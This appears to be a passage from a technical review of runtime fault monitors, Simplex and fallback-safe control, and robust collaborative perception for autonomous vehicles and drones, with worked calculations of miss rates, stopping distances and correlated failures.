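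δ + 1/(n + 1) + D

where n is the number of calibration runs with a fault. D measures how much the new conditions differ from the calibration conditions, from 0 (identical) to 1. With 99 faults, δ = 5% and unchanged conditions, the limit is 6%.

In 900 test runs, the share of missed faults stayed within the limit for every δ, and the monitor raised almost no false alarms even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor interrupted would otherwise have failed.

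Under the formula, the engineers need at least 1,000 recorded faults to guarantee a miss rate of at most one fault in 1,000. If the weather at the new airport differs from the weather during the calibration runs, D is above zero and usually unknown.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) encountered this second problem in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. They trained a classifier to recognise images after which a simulated aircraft would leave the runway. They trained it on images from three runways in the morning and at night, then tested it in the evening on the same runways and two new ones. They set the threshold to catch 99.5% of dangerous images. In the tests, the classifier caught 99.2% on average, but only 98.1% at Newark, one of the new runways, under a clear sky.

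A stricter threshold also caused more false alarms. With an ordinary threshold, the classifier caught 98.0% of dangerous images and classified 94.3% of all images correctly. The stricter threshold raised the share of dangerous images caught to 99.2% but lowered overall accuracy to 89.8%. On the other new runway, in San Francisco, accuracy under a clear sky fell from 84.8% to 72.3%.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested predicted uncertainty by training five copies of the perception network from different starting weights and treating disagreement between them as a warning. This method missed errors in some positions where all five gave the same wrong answer, probably because they were trained on the same data, and it raised false alarms in others where the aircraft would have stayed on the runway.

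### The frozen camera

Suppose the software that reads a car's front camera stops receiving new images and keeps forwarding the last one. Possenti and colleagues list buffer overflows and unstable drivers among the software faults that affect sensors, and either could cause this. If the software gives each copy a new number and timestamp, the perception network receives ten images a second that appear new but all show the same old scene.

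| Check | Does it detect the frozen image? |
|---|---|
| Sequence number and timestamp added when forwarding | No, both are new |
| Checksum or signature | No, the image is undamaged |
| Out-of-distribution score of a single image | No, the score stays the same |
| Comparison with the previous image, pixel by pixel | Yes, unless compression makes the copies differ |
| Comparison of image motion with wheel speed | Yes, but only while the car moves |
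| Comparison with LiDAR | Yes, once something in the scene has moved noticeably |

The pixel comparison works because random sensor noise makes two real images differ even when nothing moves. The comparison with wheel speed works because the view should change as the car moves. At 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 metres between images, so a parked van 20 metres ahead should look about 7% larger in the next one. But this comparison can't detect a frozen image while the car is waiting at a crossing, where an unchanged view is normal, so a pedestrian may step in front of the car unnoticed.

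A better solution is for the image sensor to number every exposure. Copies of a frame then all carry the same number, even if the software gives them new timestamps. This would still miss a fault in which the sensor keeps counting but its pixels do not update.

In the frozen-camera tests by Suh and colleagues, the robot's commands became abnormal slowly, so monitoring the car's commands instead would probably detect a failure too late.

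### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines a comparison of perception models with a search for unfamiliar scenes. Its function monitor receives object lists from several perception models that use different sensors, and compares each object's class, distance and dimensions. If the differences exceed limits from a hazard analysis, the monitor raises an alarm and the system excludes models that disagree with the majority. The monitor compares only objects within a "Safe Zone" around the car, which depends on the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. This avoids alarms about distant objects that only one sensor can detect.

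The anomaly monitor examines the camera images with autoencoders and related networks. It covers a case the function monitor would miss, where all the models make the same mistake because none of them was trained on that kind of scene.

The researchers tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. For the function monitor, they placed a box with a poster of a car in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the LiDAR model registered some points but no vehicle. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop.

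In the test of the anomaly monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The monitor flagged the scene as unfamiliar, and the car stopped and recorded the data. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recording, the model classified the person as a pedestrian and the monitor raised no alarm.

The paper's abstract mentions "extensive vehicle testing", but the evaluation covers only these two staged scenes and gives no rates of false alarms or missed faults. With only two models there is no majority, so the function monitor could detect that they disagreed about the poster but could not determine which was right. Stopping was still sensible, because there was a box in the road. The retraining test used the same scene, so it is unclear whether the model would recognise a person lying in a different street. Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative and plan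 a quantitative one on public roads.

### Why false alarms are hard to remove

A monitor that runs continuously can raise many false alarms even if each check is rarely wrong. If a car's monitor checks its inputs ten times a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. With a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each check, it raises an average of 36 false alarms an hour, far too many if the car brakes each time.

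A common way to reduce false alarms is to act only after three positive checks in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of three false positives in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which would mean about one false alarm in 28,000 hours. This delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

However, successive camera images are nearly identical, so whatever caused the first false alarm is usually still there 100 milliseconds later. Low sun, for example, may dazzle a camera for several seconds. Sinha and colleagues used only one score from each run because inputs within a run are highly correlated.

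Suppose the overall error rate is still 0.1%, but after one false positive the next check has a 90% chance of another. The 36 false positives an hour then come in about 3.6 clusters, averaging ten checks each. A cluster lasts for at least three checks with probability 0.9², or 81%, so the rule of three leaves about 2.9 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 minutes instead of one every 28,000 hours. Requiring ten positive checks in a row would still leave 1.4 an hour.

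If a real fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, only about one alarm in 2,900 is then real. Combining two different checks can help more than repeating the same one, provided they fail for different reasons. Low sun affects a camera much more than a radar, but heavy spray can affect both a camera and a LiDAR. A monitor that requires both checks to agree also misses any fault that only one of them can detect.

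### Consistency between collaborators

Shared data needs further checks, because one bad sender can mislead a car whose own sensors all work. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROBOSAC, the starting point for much of the research on this problem. ROBOSAC assumes that shared data should add to the car's own detections without contradicting them too much.

The car first runs its detector on its own data. It then picks a few collaborators at random, runs the detector again with their messages, and compares the two sets of boxes. If the difference is below a threshold, it uses the shared result. Otherwise it picks another group, and after a fixed number of failures it uses only its own data.

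If a share η of the collaborators are attackers and the car draws s of them at a time, the probability of at least one group without an attacker in N draws is

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴺ

If 20% of collaborators are attackers, drawing seven groups of three gives a 99% probability that at least one group contains no attackers. The formula treats the members of a group as if they were chosen independently, which overstates the chance of success when there are few collaborators. With one attacker among five collaborators, a group of three avoids the attacker 40% of the time, not the 51% the formula gives. In the experiment, a single draw succeeded in 45% of frames.

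That experiment used 100 frames of simulated traffic at one intersection. The attacker added small changes to its features, calculated to cause as many detection errors as possible.

| Setup | AP, IoU 0.5 | AP, IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ego-only | 63.5 | 60.1 |
| Shared data with one attacker, no defence | 39.7 | 39.0 |
| ROBOSAC, one draw per frame | 69.8 | 67.4 |
| ROBOSAC, up to seven draws | 77.3 | 74.7 |
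| Three collaborators, no attacker | 78.0 | 76.0 |

ROBOSAC recovers nearly all of the benefit of three uncompromised collaborators. It also works against attacks it was not designed for. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector trained to resist one attack scored 75.6 against that attack but 43.2 against another. ROBOSAC scored 77.9 and 74.5 against the same two attacks. However, Li and colleagues assume that an attack changes the detections noticeably, and they acknowledge that a subtler one could pass the check.

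*Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2025) calls ROBOSAC the first study of adversarial attacks in this field, although the ROBOSAC paper cites an earlier one from 2021. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) criticises ROBOSAC for needing to know the share of attackers in advance. CP-uniGuard's method does not need this figure and adjusts the threshold during operation. ROBOSAC can estimate the share by first trusting every collaborator and then trying smaller groups, but this assumes that the share stays constant, which a car can't rely on when it meets new vehicles at every junction.

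*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes newer defences that also check consistency over time. One defence learns how well each pair of participants' observations usually agree, and the fusion step gives less weight to observations that do not fit that pattern. The survey treats faulty and malicious senders as part of the same problem, which makes sense because a roadside unit with a badly aligned sensor can contradict its neighbours just as an attacker does.

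### When only the roadside unit can detect the pedestrian

Suppose a roadside unit reports a pedestrian behind a parked van, and the approaching car detects nobody there. A consistency check counts this as a disagreement, but the message is valuable because the car could not detect the pedestrian itself.

A fixed limit on how far a message may differ from the car's own detections can reject useful messages and accept false ones. Suppose the difference is the share of boxes without a counterpart, and the limit is 0.3. The car detects four vehicles, and the message contains those four plus a pedestrian hidden behind a van. One box in five has no counterpart, so the difference is 0.2 and the car accepts the message. If the message also contains two cyclists behind the van, the difference is three in seven, or 0.43, and the car rejects it. The more hidden road users a message contains, the more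 likely the car is to reject it, yet an attacker could add one invented pedestrian and stay below the limit.

ROBOSAC's gains over ego-only detection show that its check lets many new objects through. But Li and colleagues did not separately test objects that only one collaborator could detect, so we don't know how often the check would discard a report like this one.

A better check accounts for what the car can observe. Suppose that, based on the unit's past record, 90% of the pedestrians it reports are real. If it reports one in plain view of the car, and the car detects 95% of such pedestrians, the car's failure to detect her is strong evidence against the report. The odds that she is real fall from 9:1 to 0.45:1, a probability of 31%. If the reported position is behind the van, the car would detect nobody whether she was there or not, so the probability stays at 90%.

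The car can still test the unit where their views overlap. If the unit correctly reports three moving vehicles that the car also detects, its clock, position and sensor are probably working. This is weaker evidence about the space behind the van, because mud may cover only part of the unit's lens, and an attacker could report everything in the overlap correctly and lie about the rest. A second roadside unit with a view behind the van could confirm the report. Without one, the car can confirm it only when the pedestrian steps out, so the planner has to choose a response before then.

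## Fallback architectures: stopping safely or continuing in a degraded mode

Suppose a robotaxi is carrying a passenger at 50 km/h when its front LiDAR fails. The cameras, radars and side LiDARs still work, and a monitor has reported the fault. The car must either stop or continue without the front LiDAR.

A fail-safe car moves to a state that its designers consider safe, usually a stop. A robotaxi, for example, might brake in its lane and switch on its hazard lights. A fail-operational car continues its task, using its remaining sensors to take the passenger to her destination. In graceful degradation, the car gives up some abilities to keep others. It might drive on at no more than 30 km/h and avoid turns across oncoming traffic.

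The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that the car should reach when it cannot complete its trip. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, give stopping on the road shoulder as an example. If the nearest shoulder is 300 metres away, the robotaxi has to drive for 36 seconds at 30 km/h without its front LiDAR. Even a car that only needs to stop may therefore have to be fail-operational for a while.

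Whether a car can continue in a degraded mode depends on its software as well as its spare sensors. In Park and colleagues' tests, BEVFusion detected almost nothing after losing all LiDAR data, even with six working cameras.

### The Simplex architecture

Stopping is much easier than driving through a city, so a much simpler program can do it, and engineers can check a simple program thoroughly. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, therefore pairs a complex controller, such as a neural network, with a simple safety controller that engineers have verified. The complex controller drives while everything works, and the safety controller can take over when something fails. A decision module determines which controller's commands reach the vehicle.

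According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally wanted a safe way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update software while a system was running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the aviation example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safety controller has a single predefined manoeuvre, a roll and a pull.

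The complex controller does not need to be verified, but the decision module must switch to the safety controller while it can still recover the system. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it violates no safety limit, and as recoverable if the safety controller, starting from there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car driving at 54 km/h towards a wall five metres away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car cannot stop in time.

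The decision module checks the state only at intervals, so it needs a margin. Designers often use the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. If the state is closer than this margin to the edge of the recoverable set, the module switches to the safety controller.

In traffic, which states are recoverable also depends on what other road users do. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates the area the ego vehicle could reach over a short period and the area an opposing vehicle would occupy if it kept its speed and direction. If the two areas overlap, the safety controller takes over. The assumption of constant speed and direction fails if the opposing vehicle suddenly swerves.

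The decision module can also return control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. If a LiDAR has a loose connector, the module should probably wait until the sensor has worked for some time, or the car could switch back and forth between controllers.

### How much free road a stop needs

For a safety controller that brakes in a straight line, the recoverable states follow from a short calculation. Let v be the car's speed, τ the time without valid data after which it starts to brake, and a its braking rate. The distance it needs is

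d = v · τ + v² / (2a)

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a timeout of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car travels 4.5 metres during the timeout and 22.5 metres while braking, or 27 metres in total. The last valid data must therefore have shown that the next 27 metres were free. If the decision module checks the free distance ten times a second, that distance can shrink by 1.5 metres between checks, so the module has to start braking when less than 28.5 metres remain.

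The distance grows quickly with speed and reaches 99 metres at 30 metres per second. If only 20 metres of road are known to be free, the car should drive no faster than 12.7 metres per second, or 46 km/h. Shortening the timeout to 0.1 seconds would save 3 metres at the original speed but cause more false alarms. Old data has the same effect as a longer timeout. If the last observation was 0.2 seconds old when it arrived, the car needs another 3 metres.

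The road must also stay free until the car has stopped, which takes 3.3 seconds including the timeout. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 5 metres in that time. A car that loses all perception can therefore hit someone who was well outside its path in the last valid frame, even if all 27 metres ahead were empty.

### Keeping a fallback plan available

Some fallbacks require more than an immediate stop. A drone that loses its camera, for example, has to land, and there may be a busy road below it. Simplex's decision module also needs the current state, which is difficult to determine when perception has failed. Sinha and colleagues designed Fallback-Safe MPC to address these two problems.

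In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans several steps ahead, executes the first step, then replans from the latest data. Sinha and colleagues' version uses x̂, the perception network's estimate of the full state x, and y, a fallback measurement from simpler sensors. The fallback measurement, such as wheel speed, contains less information, but they assume it is always right.

Perception counts as reliable while its error e stays within a chosen set E:

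e = x − x̂ ∈ E

If the designers choose a larger set, the controller has to stay farther from hazards in normal operation but triggers the fallback less often.

The designers also specify a recovery set X_R of states in which a simple recovery policy can keep the system safe indefinitely using only y, despite any disturbances within known limits. For a drone, the set could contain all states in which it has landed in a field, and the policy would be to leave the motors off.

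At each step, the controller computes a normal plan u and a fallback plan u^F, which may use only y. Let R_k be the set of all states the system could be in after k steps of the fallback plan, given every error in E and every possible disturbance. The controller looks for the best normal plan that satisfies these conditions:

- R_k contains only safe states, for k = 0, 1, …, T
- R_(T+1) lies entirely within the recovery set X_R
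- u₀ = u₀^F

It also keeps all commands within the limits of the motors or brakes.

The last condition makes both plans begin with the same command. If the monitor raises an alarm one step after the controller executes this command, the system has already completed the first step of the fallback plan. It can continue with the second step instead of computing a new plan from a position estimate that may be wrong. After T more steps, it is in the recovery set, and the recovery policy takes over.

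The controller cannot use a command that would leave the system without a valid fallback plan, so the fallback affects driving even when nothing has failed. For example, a robotaxi with this controller would slow down whenever the stretch of road confirmed to be clear became too short to stop in.

### What the guarantee covers

Sinha and colleagues prove that the system stays within its safety limits, before and after an alarm, if a valid pair of plans exists at the start, the monitor does not raise an alarm at the first step, and the perception error stays within E until the alarm. The main idea is that if a valid plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step, because the controller can always reuse the rest of its last fallback plan and add one step of the recovery policy.

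Missed faults are the remaining risk, so the monitor's limit on them also limits the probability that the whole system becomes unsafe during a run. In the earlier example with 99 recorded faults, the limit was 6%, so the system stays safe throughout a run with a probability of at least 94%. This assumes that operation matches calibration, which holds if the range of conditions stays the same and the engineers calibrate with the controller used in operation, using the true perception error to trigger the fallback during calibration.

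The proof also requires a correct model of how the vehicle moves, known limits on disturbances, and a fallback measurement that never fails. A power cut that disabled both the camera and the wheel-speed sensors would violate the last assumption. The proof also depends on the designers' choice of recovery set. It treats an aircraft standing still on a runway as safe, which would be wrong if another aircraft were about to land there.

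### Tests with a drone and an aircraft

Sinha and colleagues first simulated a drone in two dimensions. While its vision worked, its position estimate stayed within a box 10 centimetres wide, and after a failure the estimate was random.

In one test, the drone lost its vision 1.5 seconds into a landing. With Fallback-Safe MPC, it aborted the landing and flew up into open space, but it crashed with a controller that assumed perception would always work. In another test, the drone had to cross a strip of ground where it must not land, such as a road. Fallback-Safe MPC kept a landing site on the near side available, slowed down, and continued once it had found a plan that reached the far side. A third controller, which looked for a fallback only after the fault, had to land on the strip.

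These tests used a perfect monitor, so they show the value of planning ahead but not how the method performs when the monitor misses a fault. The simulated aircraft used the real monitor and braked to a stop as its fallback. It never left the runway when the limit on missed faults was 10%. Without a fallback, it left the runway in all 20 example runs after rain began at 20 seconds.

The method cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a few seconds of glare could end the aircraft's trip. A robotaxi with the same limitation would stop for many momentary faults.

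### Slowing down or using a backup sensor

A vehicle could also respond to an alarm by slowing down or by steering with a backup sensor. The failures in Chakraborty and colleagues' taxiing simulation help to compare these options, because some came from wrong estimates and others from a lack of room to turn.

Their aircraft taxied at a constant 5 metres per second, steered by a network that used images from a camera on the right wing. The researchers calculated from which starting positions it would leave the runway within ten seconds. In one morning run, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centre line and steered the aircraft off. From the same position at night, the marking was too dark to cause the mistake, so the aircraft stayed on the runway. From another position, only the night run failed, because the network couldn't detect the centre line.

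A backup sensor that does not depend on runway markings, such as satellite positioning, could correct both errors. If the aircraft only slowed down, it would still head for the wrong line, but there would be more time for the estimate to improve or for the aircraft to stop.

Other failures began close to the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards. Here a better position estimate may not be enough. In the study's model, the aircraft moves sideways at v · sin θ, where θ is its angle to the runway. If it turns back at a constant rate ω, it drifts sideways before it is parallel to the runway by

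s = v · (1 − cos θ) / ω

With an angle of 30 degrees and an assumed turn rate of 20 degrees per second, the aircraft drifts 1.9 metres at 5 metres per second and just under 1 metre at half that speed. If the edge is 1.5 metres away, the aircraft has to slow down to stay on the runway, however good its sensors are. Real wheeled vehicles gain less from slowing down, because at full steering lock they follow the same curve at any speed, so they would have to stop before the edge.

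Chakraborty and colleagues' monitor does not check the Simplex condition. Some of the images it learned to recognise as dangerous come from positions where no fallback could save the aircraft, so an alarm can be correct but too late.

### A formal definition of a safe stop

Zheng and colleagues put these fallbacks into a common mathematical form. They describe a situation by the vehicle's state x and a mode σ, such as "front LiDAR working" or "front LiDAR failed". A change of mode can alter how the vehicle moves (when a tyre bursts), what it can observe (when a sensor fails) or which states are safe (when a parked van blocks the view of a crossing).

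Each mode has a set of safe states, X_safe, and within it a smaller set of minimal risk states, X_MRC. A policy is a valid fail-safe policy for the mode if there is some finite time K for which

x_k ∈ X_safe for 0 ≤ k ≤ K, and x_k ∈ X_MRC for all k ≥ K

This means the robotaxi must reach the shoulder within a limited time, avoid collisions on the way, and then stay there. It fails if it circles the block safely forever, because it never reaches a minimal risk state, or if it cuts off a cyclist to get to the shoulder, because it leaves the safe states on the way.

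Such a policy may not exist by the time the car detects the fault. Zheng and colleagues define the inevitable failure set as all states from which every possible command leads to failure. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 22 metres ahead and the car has no room to swerve, the car is already in this set.

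The review distinguishes reactive methods, which respond once the mode is known, from proactive ones, which plan for several possible modes in advance. A proactive planner computes a separate branch for each mode but requires the same commands on all branches until the car can detect which mode applies. Fallback-Safe MPC works this way, planning one branch for working perception and one for failed perception, with the same command on both for the first step only. According to Zheng and colleagues, most research on faults inside the vehicle covers reactive methods.

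One practical fallback for lost sensors, Blind Safe Stop, brings a car to a halt using only wheel-speed and steering sensors. Other methods place imaginary obstacles in the area that a failed sensor no longer covers, so that the planner treats it as occupied. If the robotaxi lost its front LiDAR, it would then drive as though there might be an obstacle anywhere that only that LiDAR had covered.

Zheng and colleagues consider fail-safe supervision an open problem. Most methods assume the car detects a fault immediately and unambiguously, but a sensor can drift out of calibration over weeks. Many also assume other road users follow traffic rules. Proofs about switching between modes do not automatically hold for a real car during an emergency stop at speed. Few researchers connect their minimal risk states to the definitions in regulations.

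### A language model in place of a fixed stop

A stop can be unnecessary, for instance when dirt hides only a small part of the image and the road ahead is clear. *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing fixed stops with the judgement of a language model that can process images. The system, LLM-RCO, takes over from the normal driving network when part of the camera image is missing.

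The language model first uses several earlier images to infer what the missing region might contain and how it might be moving. It then decides whether to drive on or to stop and observe, and writes a short list of actions, each with a condition. Before each action, a rule-based verifier checks the condition. The verifier tests whether the missing region has shifted, and whether missing regions and detected road users together fill more than 5% of the image, which it treats as an immediate hazard. If the condition does not hold, the model makes a new plan. The model also sets general limits, such as a following distance, for the current weather and traffic.

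Hu and colleagues tested LLM-RCO in the CARLA simulator on 36 routes with two driving networks, TransFuser and InterFuser. They masked all objects of one kind in the camera images and handed control to LLM-RCO whenever a mask appeared. The table gives driving scores without and with LLM-RCO, which used the small language model GPT-4o-mini.

| Masked objects | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
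| None | 13.2 | 71.3 |
| Traffic lights | 4.9 → 11.0 | 27.4 → 30.7 |
| Stop signs | 2.2 → 2.7 | 21.2 → 21.2 |
| Pedestrians | 0.3 → 1.9 | 15.1 → 20.0 |
| Bicycles | 6.5 → 9.1 | 36.5 → 41.8 |

LLM-RCO improves most of the scores but restores only a small part of what InterFuser lost. InterFuser's gains are also smaller than the standard deviation across its three runs without LLM-RCO, so they could be due to chance.

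These scores exclude the language model's response time. A second test included that time and had a 30-minute limit. With bicycles masked, TransFuser's driving score rose from 6.4 to 26.3, although the share of the route it completed fell from 38% to 33%. The score improved because there were fewer collisions and traffic violations, but a shorter drive also leaves less opportunity for them.

Hu and colleagues then added the parts of the system one at a time in the bicycle test. With TransFuser, inferring hazards and planning with the language model raised the score from 5.0 to 15.3, and the rule-based verifier produced the largest gain, raising it to 26.5. With InterFuser, planning alone lowered the score from 31.3 to 28.9, and the complete system reached 32.9.

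The main comparison is between LLM-RCO and networks that keep driving with masked images. It does not include a car that slows down and stops, so the results do not show that LLM-RCO is better than the fixed stop it is meant to replace.

### Who checks the replacement

In the Simplex architecture, the backup can be trusted because it is simple enough to verify. LLM-RCO instead uses a backup that is at least as hard to verify as the network it overrides. Zheng and colleagues report that methods for physical hazards usually come with formal guarantees, while methods for situations that are unfamiliar or require understanding a scene rely heavily on tests.

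In Hu and colleagues' tests, the language models were good at inferring hidden traffic lights and stop signs but poor at inferring pedestrians and bicycles. Extra training on 53,895 short video clips helped. Newer models would probably do better still, but higher average accuracy does not limit how bad a single mistake can be.

The verifier's 5% rule also does little to protect pedestrians. Suppose a camera has a 90-degree horizontal view and the usual 4:3 image format. At a distance of 3 metres, the image covers an area 6 metres wide and 4.5 metres high. A pedestrian's box of 1.7 by 0.6 metres fills less than 4% of it, so if nothing else is nearby, she does not count as an immediate hazard under the rule.

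*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* mentions an approach that makes no assumptions about the backup controller, so another part of the system must catch its errors. For example, a language model could propose actions to a controller like Fallback-Safe MPC, which would reject any that left the car without a verified way to stop. A bad proposal would cause a delay but would not remove the fallback. Hu and colleagues did not test this combination.

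### Backups that fail together

Engineers often justify a backup by multiplying failure probabilities. If each of two computers fails in one hour out of 10,000, the chance that both fail in the same hour appears to be one in 100 million. But the probability that A and B both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability that B fails given that A has failed. It equals P(B) only if the failures are independent. If 1% of each computer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply, the chance of losing both in an hour is about one in a million. That is a hundred times the original estimate. A third computer on the same supply would hardly lower it.

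Weather can make two sensors fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose heavy spray occurs during 2% of driving time, and the camera and the LiDAR each fail half of the time in spray, independently of each other, and never otherwise. Both then fail at once 2% × ½ × ½ = 0.5% of the time. This is 50 times the 0.01% we would get by multiplying their overall failure rates of 1% each, which would treat the failures as independent across all driving time.

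| Shared cause | What can fail together | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Both driving computers | Separate batteries and wiring |
| In-vehicle network | All sensors connected through one switch | A second network path |
| Operating system | The complex and the safety controller | Separate hardware and software |
| Training data | Two networks that never trained on people lying in the road | A detector that does not use learning |
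| Weather | Camera and LiDAR in spray | Radar |

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An operating system fault that crashes the safety controller or the decision module removes that protection.

Aslam and colleagues address the problem of shared training data in their Connected Dependability Cage. If the anomaly monitor flags an unfamiliar scene, the car can switch from its learned perception models to a conventional program. This program groups neighbouring LiDAR points into clusters and uses fixed rules to classify them by shape and size. For example, a rectangle might be a vehicle and a cylinder a pedestrian. The program can detect objects that no network was trained on.

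However, the conventional program needs LiDAR. When the robotaxi's front LiDAR fails, the program loses its data for that area at the same moment as any learned model that uses the same sensor. The two paths fail independently on unfamiliar objects, but a broken shared sensor affects both. The car stopped in both of the researchers' staged tests, so they don't show how well it would drive on the backup path.

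Redundancy also adds parts that can fail. Zheng and colleagues note that the logic for voting or for handing over between two systems can fail in its own ways, and that research on algorithms rarely covers these failures. They also note that duplicate hardware adds cost and weight.

### Which redundancy a Level 4 car needs

A Level 4 car drives itself within a defined range of places and conditions, without relying on a human to take over. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) argues that the spare hardware such a car needs depends on what it must do after a fault. For example, if a robotaxi loses its front LiDAR, the remaining sensors must support normal city driving if it has to finish its trip, but can cover much less if it only has to stop.

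They modelled a car with 18 components: eight sensors, two computers, two network paths, two power supplies, and four steering and braking units. For every fault, they calculated how much of each ability the car retained. The car needed at least 70% of its original perception performance in every required direction to keep driving, and at least 50% to reach a stop.

The car failed this test in six cases where it was supposed to keep driving after sensor faults. The largest shortfall, 13 percentage points, was for the speed of objects ahead when the radars failed in fog. Cameras and LiDAR measure speed less well than radar, and fog weakens both.

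Ferreira and Fallahi then kept the hardware the same and varied the required response to five kinds of sensor fault: camera failure, LiDAR failure, radar failure, misalignment and dirt. After each fault, the car had to either keep driving or stop, which gives 32 combinations. It passed in only four of them, all of which required it to stop after a camera, LiDAR or radar failure.

Even then, the rear camera was the only component the car could do without, and only under two of the four passing combinations. The researchers found no pair of components that they could remove together.

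The design with the largest saving, about 5.5% of lifetime cost, removed the rear LiDAR and transferred part of its function to the front LiDAR. This makes the car more dependent on the front LiDAR, so in the model the transferred function fails when the front LiDAR fails.

Ferreira and Fallahi chose the sensor abilities, thresholds and costs to demonstrate the method rather than measuring them, and they warn against applying the results to commercial cars. Their formula for combining sensors also leaves out common causes of failure, which engineers would have to model separately. For the robotaxi in heavy spray, that omission could matter more than the number of sensors.

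The cost calculation leaves out interrupted trips, towing and idle vehicles, so stopping looks cheaper than it is. Those costs are small when one car stops at the roadside but much larger when a shared fault stops a whole fleet.

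## Designing fallbacks for systems that depend on shared or remote views

When a radio link fails, one car may lose only a warning it could manage without, while a remotely driven car loses contact with its driver. The table orders systems by how much they depend on the link.

| Role of the outside data | Example | Response when the link fails | What the car must do without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
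| Bonus | A roadside unit reports a hidden pedestrian | Continue at the same speed | Drive normally |
| Condition for driving faster | A roadside unit confirms that a hidden area is empty | Slow down before the confirmation is out of date | Drive at a lower speed |
| Only view | Sensors in a garage guide the car to a parking space | Stop | Notice the silence and brake |
| Remote driver | A person steers over the mobile network | Stop in as safe a place as possible | Notice the loss, stay on the road and brake |

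Greater dependence on shared or remote views does not always make the fallback harder to build. A car that parks itself moves slowly with nobody inside, so it can stop almost anywhere. Stopping safely is harder for a remotely driven car, which may be in a bend at 80 km/h.

### The asymmetric rule

If shared data is only a bonus, designers can follow a simple rule: a received object may make the car slow down, but a received "all clear" may not make it speed up. Let v_own be the highest speed at which the car can stop for anything its own sensors may reveal, and v_received the highest speed at which it can respond to the objects that others report. The car then drives no faster than

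v = min(v_own, v_received)

If nobody reports an object, v_received is unlimited and v_own applies. An empty object list, a lost message and a broken radio therefore all have the same effect. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, a message may move the car into a mode with fewer safe states but never out of one.

The rule protects people only if v_own already allows for hidden road users. *Shared Situational Awareness with V2X Communication and Set-membership Estimation* (2023) notes that a car without outside data can only slow down enough to cope with whoever might appear. The planner in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) treats all space outside the car's view as possibly containing obstacles, calculates where they could move, and accepts only paths that leave a fail-safe manoeuvre available. It had no collisions in three intersection scenarios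 with blocked views.

Suppose a parked van limits the road that the car can verify as free to the next 15 metres. With a reaction time τ of 0.3 seconds and braking at a = 5 metres per second squared, solving the stopping condition for speed gives

v_own = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad) = −1.5 + √(2.25 + 150) ≈ 10.8 m/s

which is 39 km/h. A roadside unit that can verify 27 metres would justify 15 metres per second (54 km/h), if the car trusted it. But if the link then fails and a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car covers 4.5 metres before it brakes and hits her at 39 km/h. At v_own, it would have stopped just in front of her.

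### Three tests at the parked van

In the first test, the pedestrian is behind the van, and the roadside unit reports her when the car is 40 metres away. Travelling at 10.8 metres per second, the car can stop before the van by braking gently at 1.6 metres per second squared, whereas without the message it might need an emergency stop.

*A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception* (2022) simulated a similar case at an intersection. A car was planning to turn right, and its only information about two pedestrians came from another vehicle's messages. After 8.64 seconds its planner could no longer find a free path, so the car prepared to stop and let them cross. It began its turn at 19.78 seconds, when the area was clear.

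If the report is false and nobody is behind the van, the car loses about four seconds by slowing gently to 5 metres per second, driving 20 metres at that speed and accelerating again. It never needs to brake hard for an unconfirmed report, because at v_own it can still stop if someone appears. A faulty or malicious unit could delay every passing car this way, so the car still needs consistency checks to identify senders that are often wrong. A false "all clear" has no effect under the rule.

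In the last test, the pedestrian is there but the message about her is lost. Without the early warning, the car passes at v_own, as it would without a radio, and can still stop if she steps out 15 metres ahead.

### What the rule costs

A car takes 18.5 seconds to drive down a 200-metre street lined with parked vans at 10.8 metres per second, and 13.3 seconds at 15. Ignoring every "all clear" therefore adds about five seconds to the trip, even on days when the link works perfectly.

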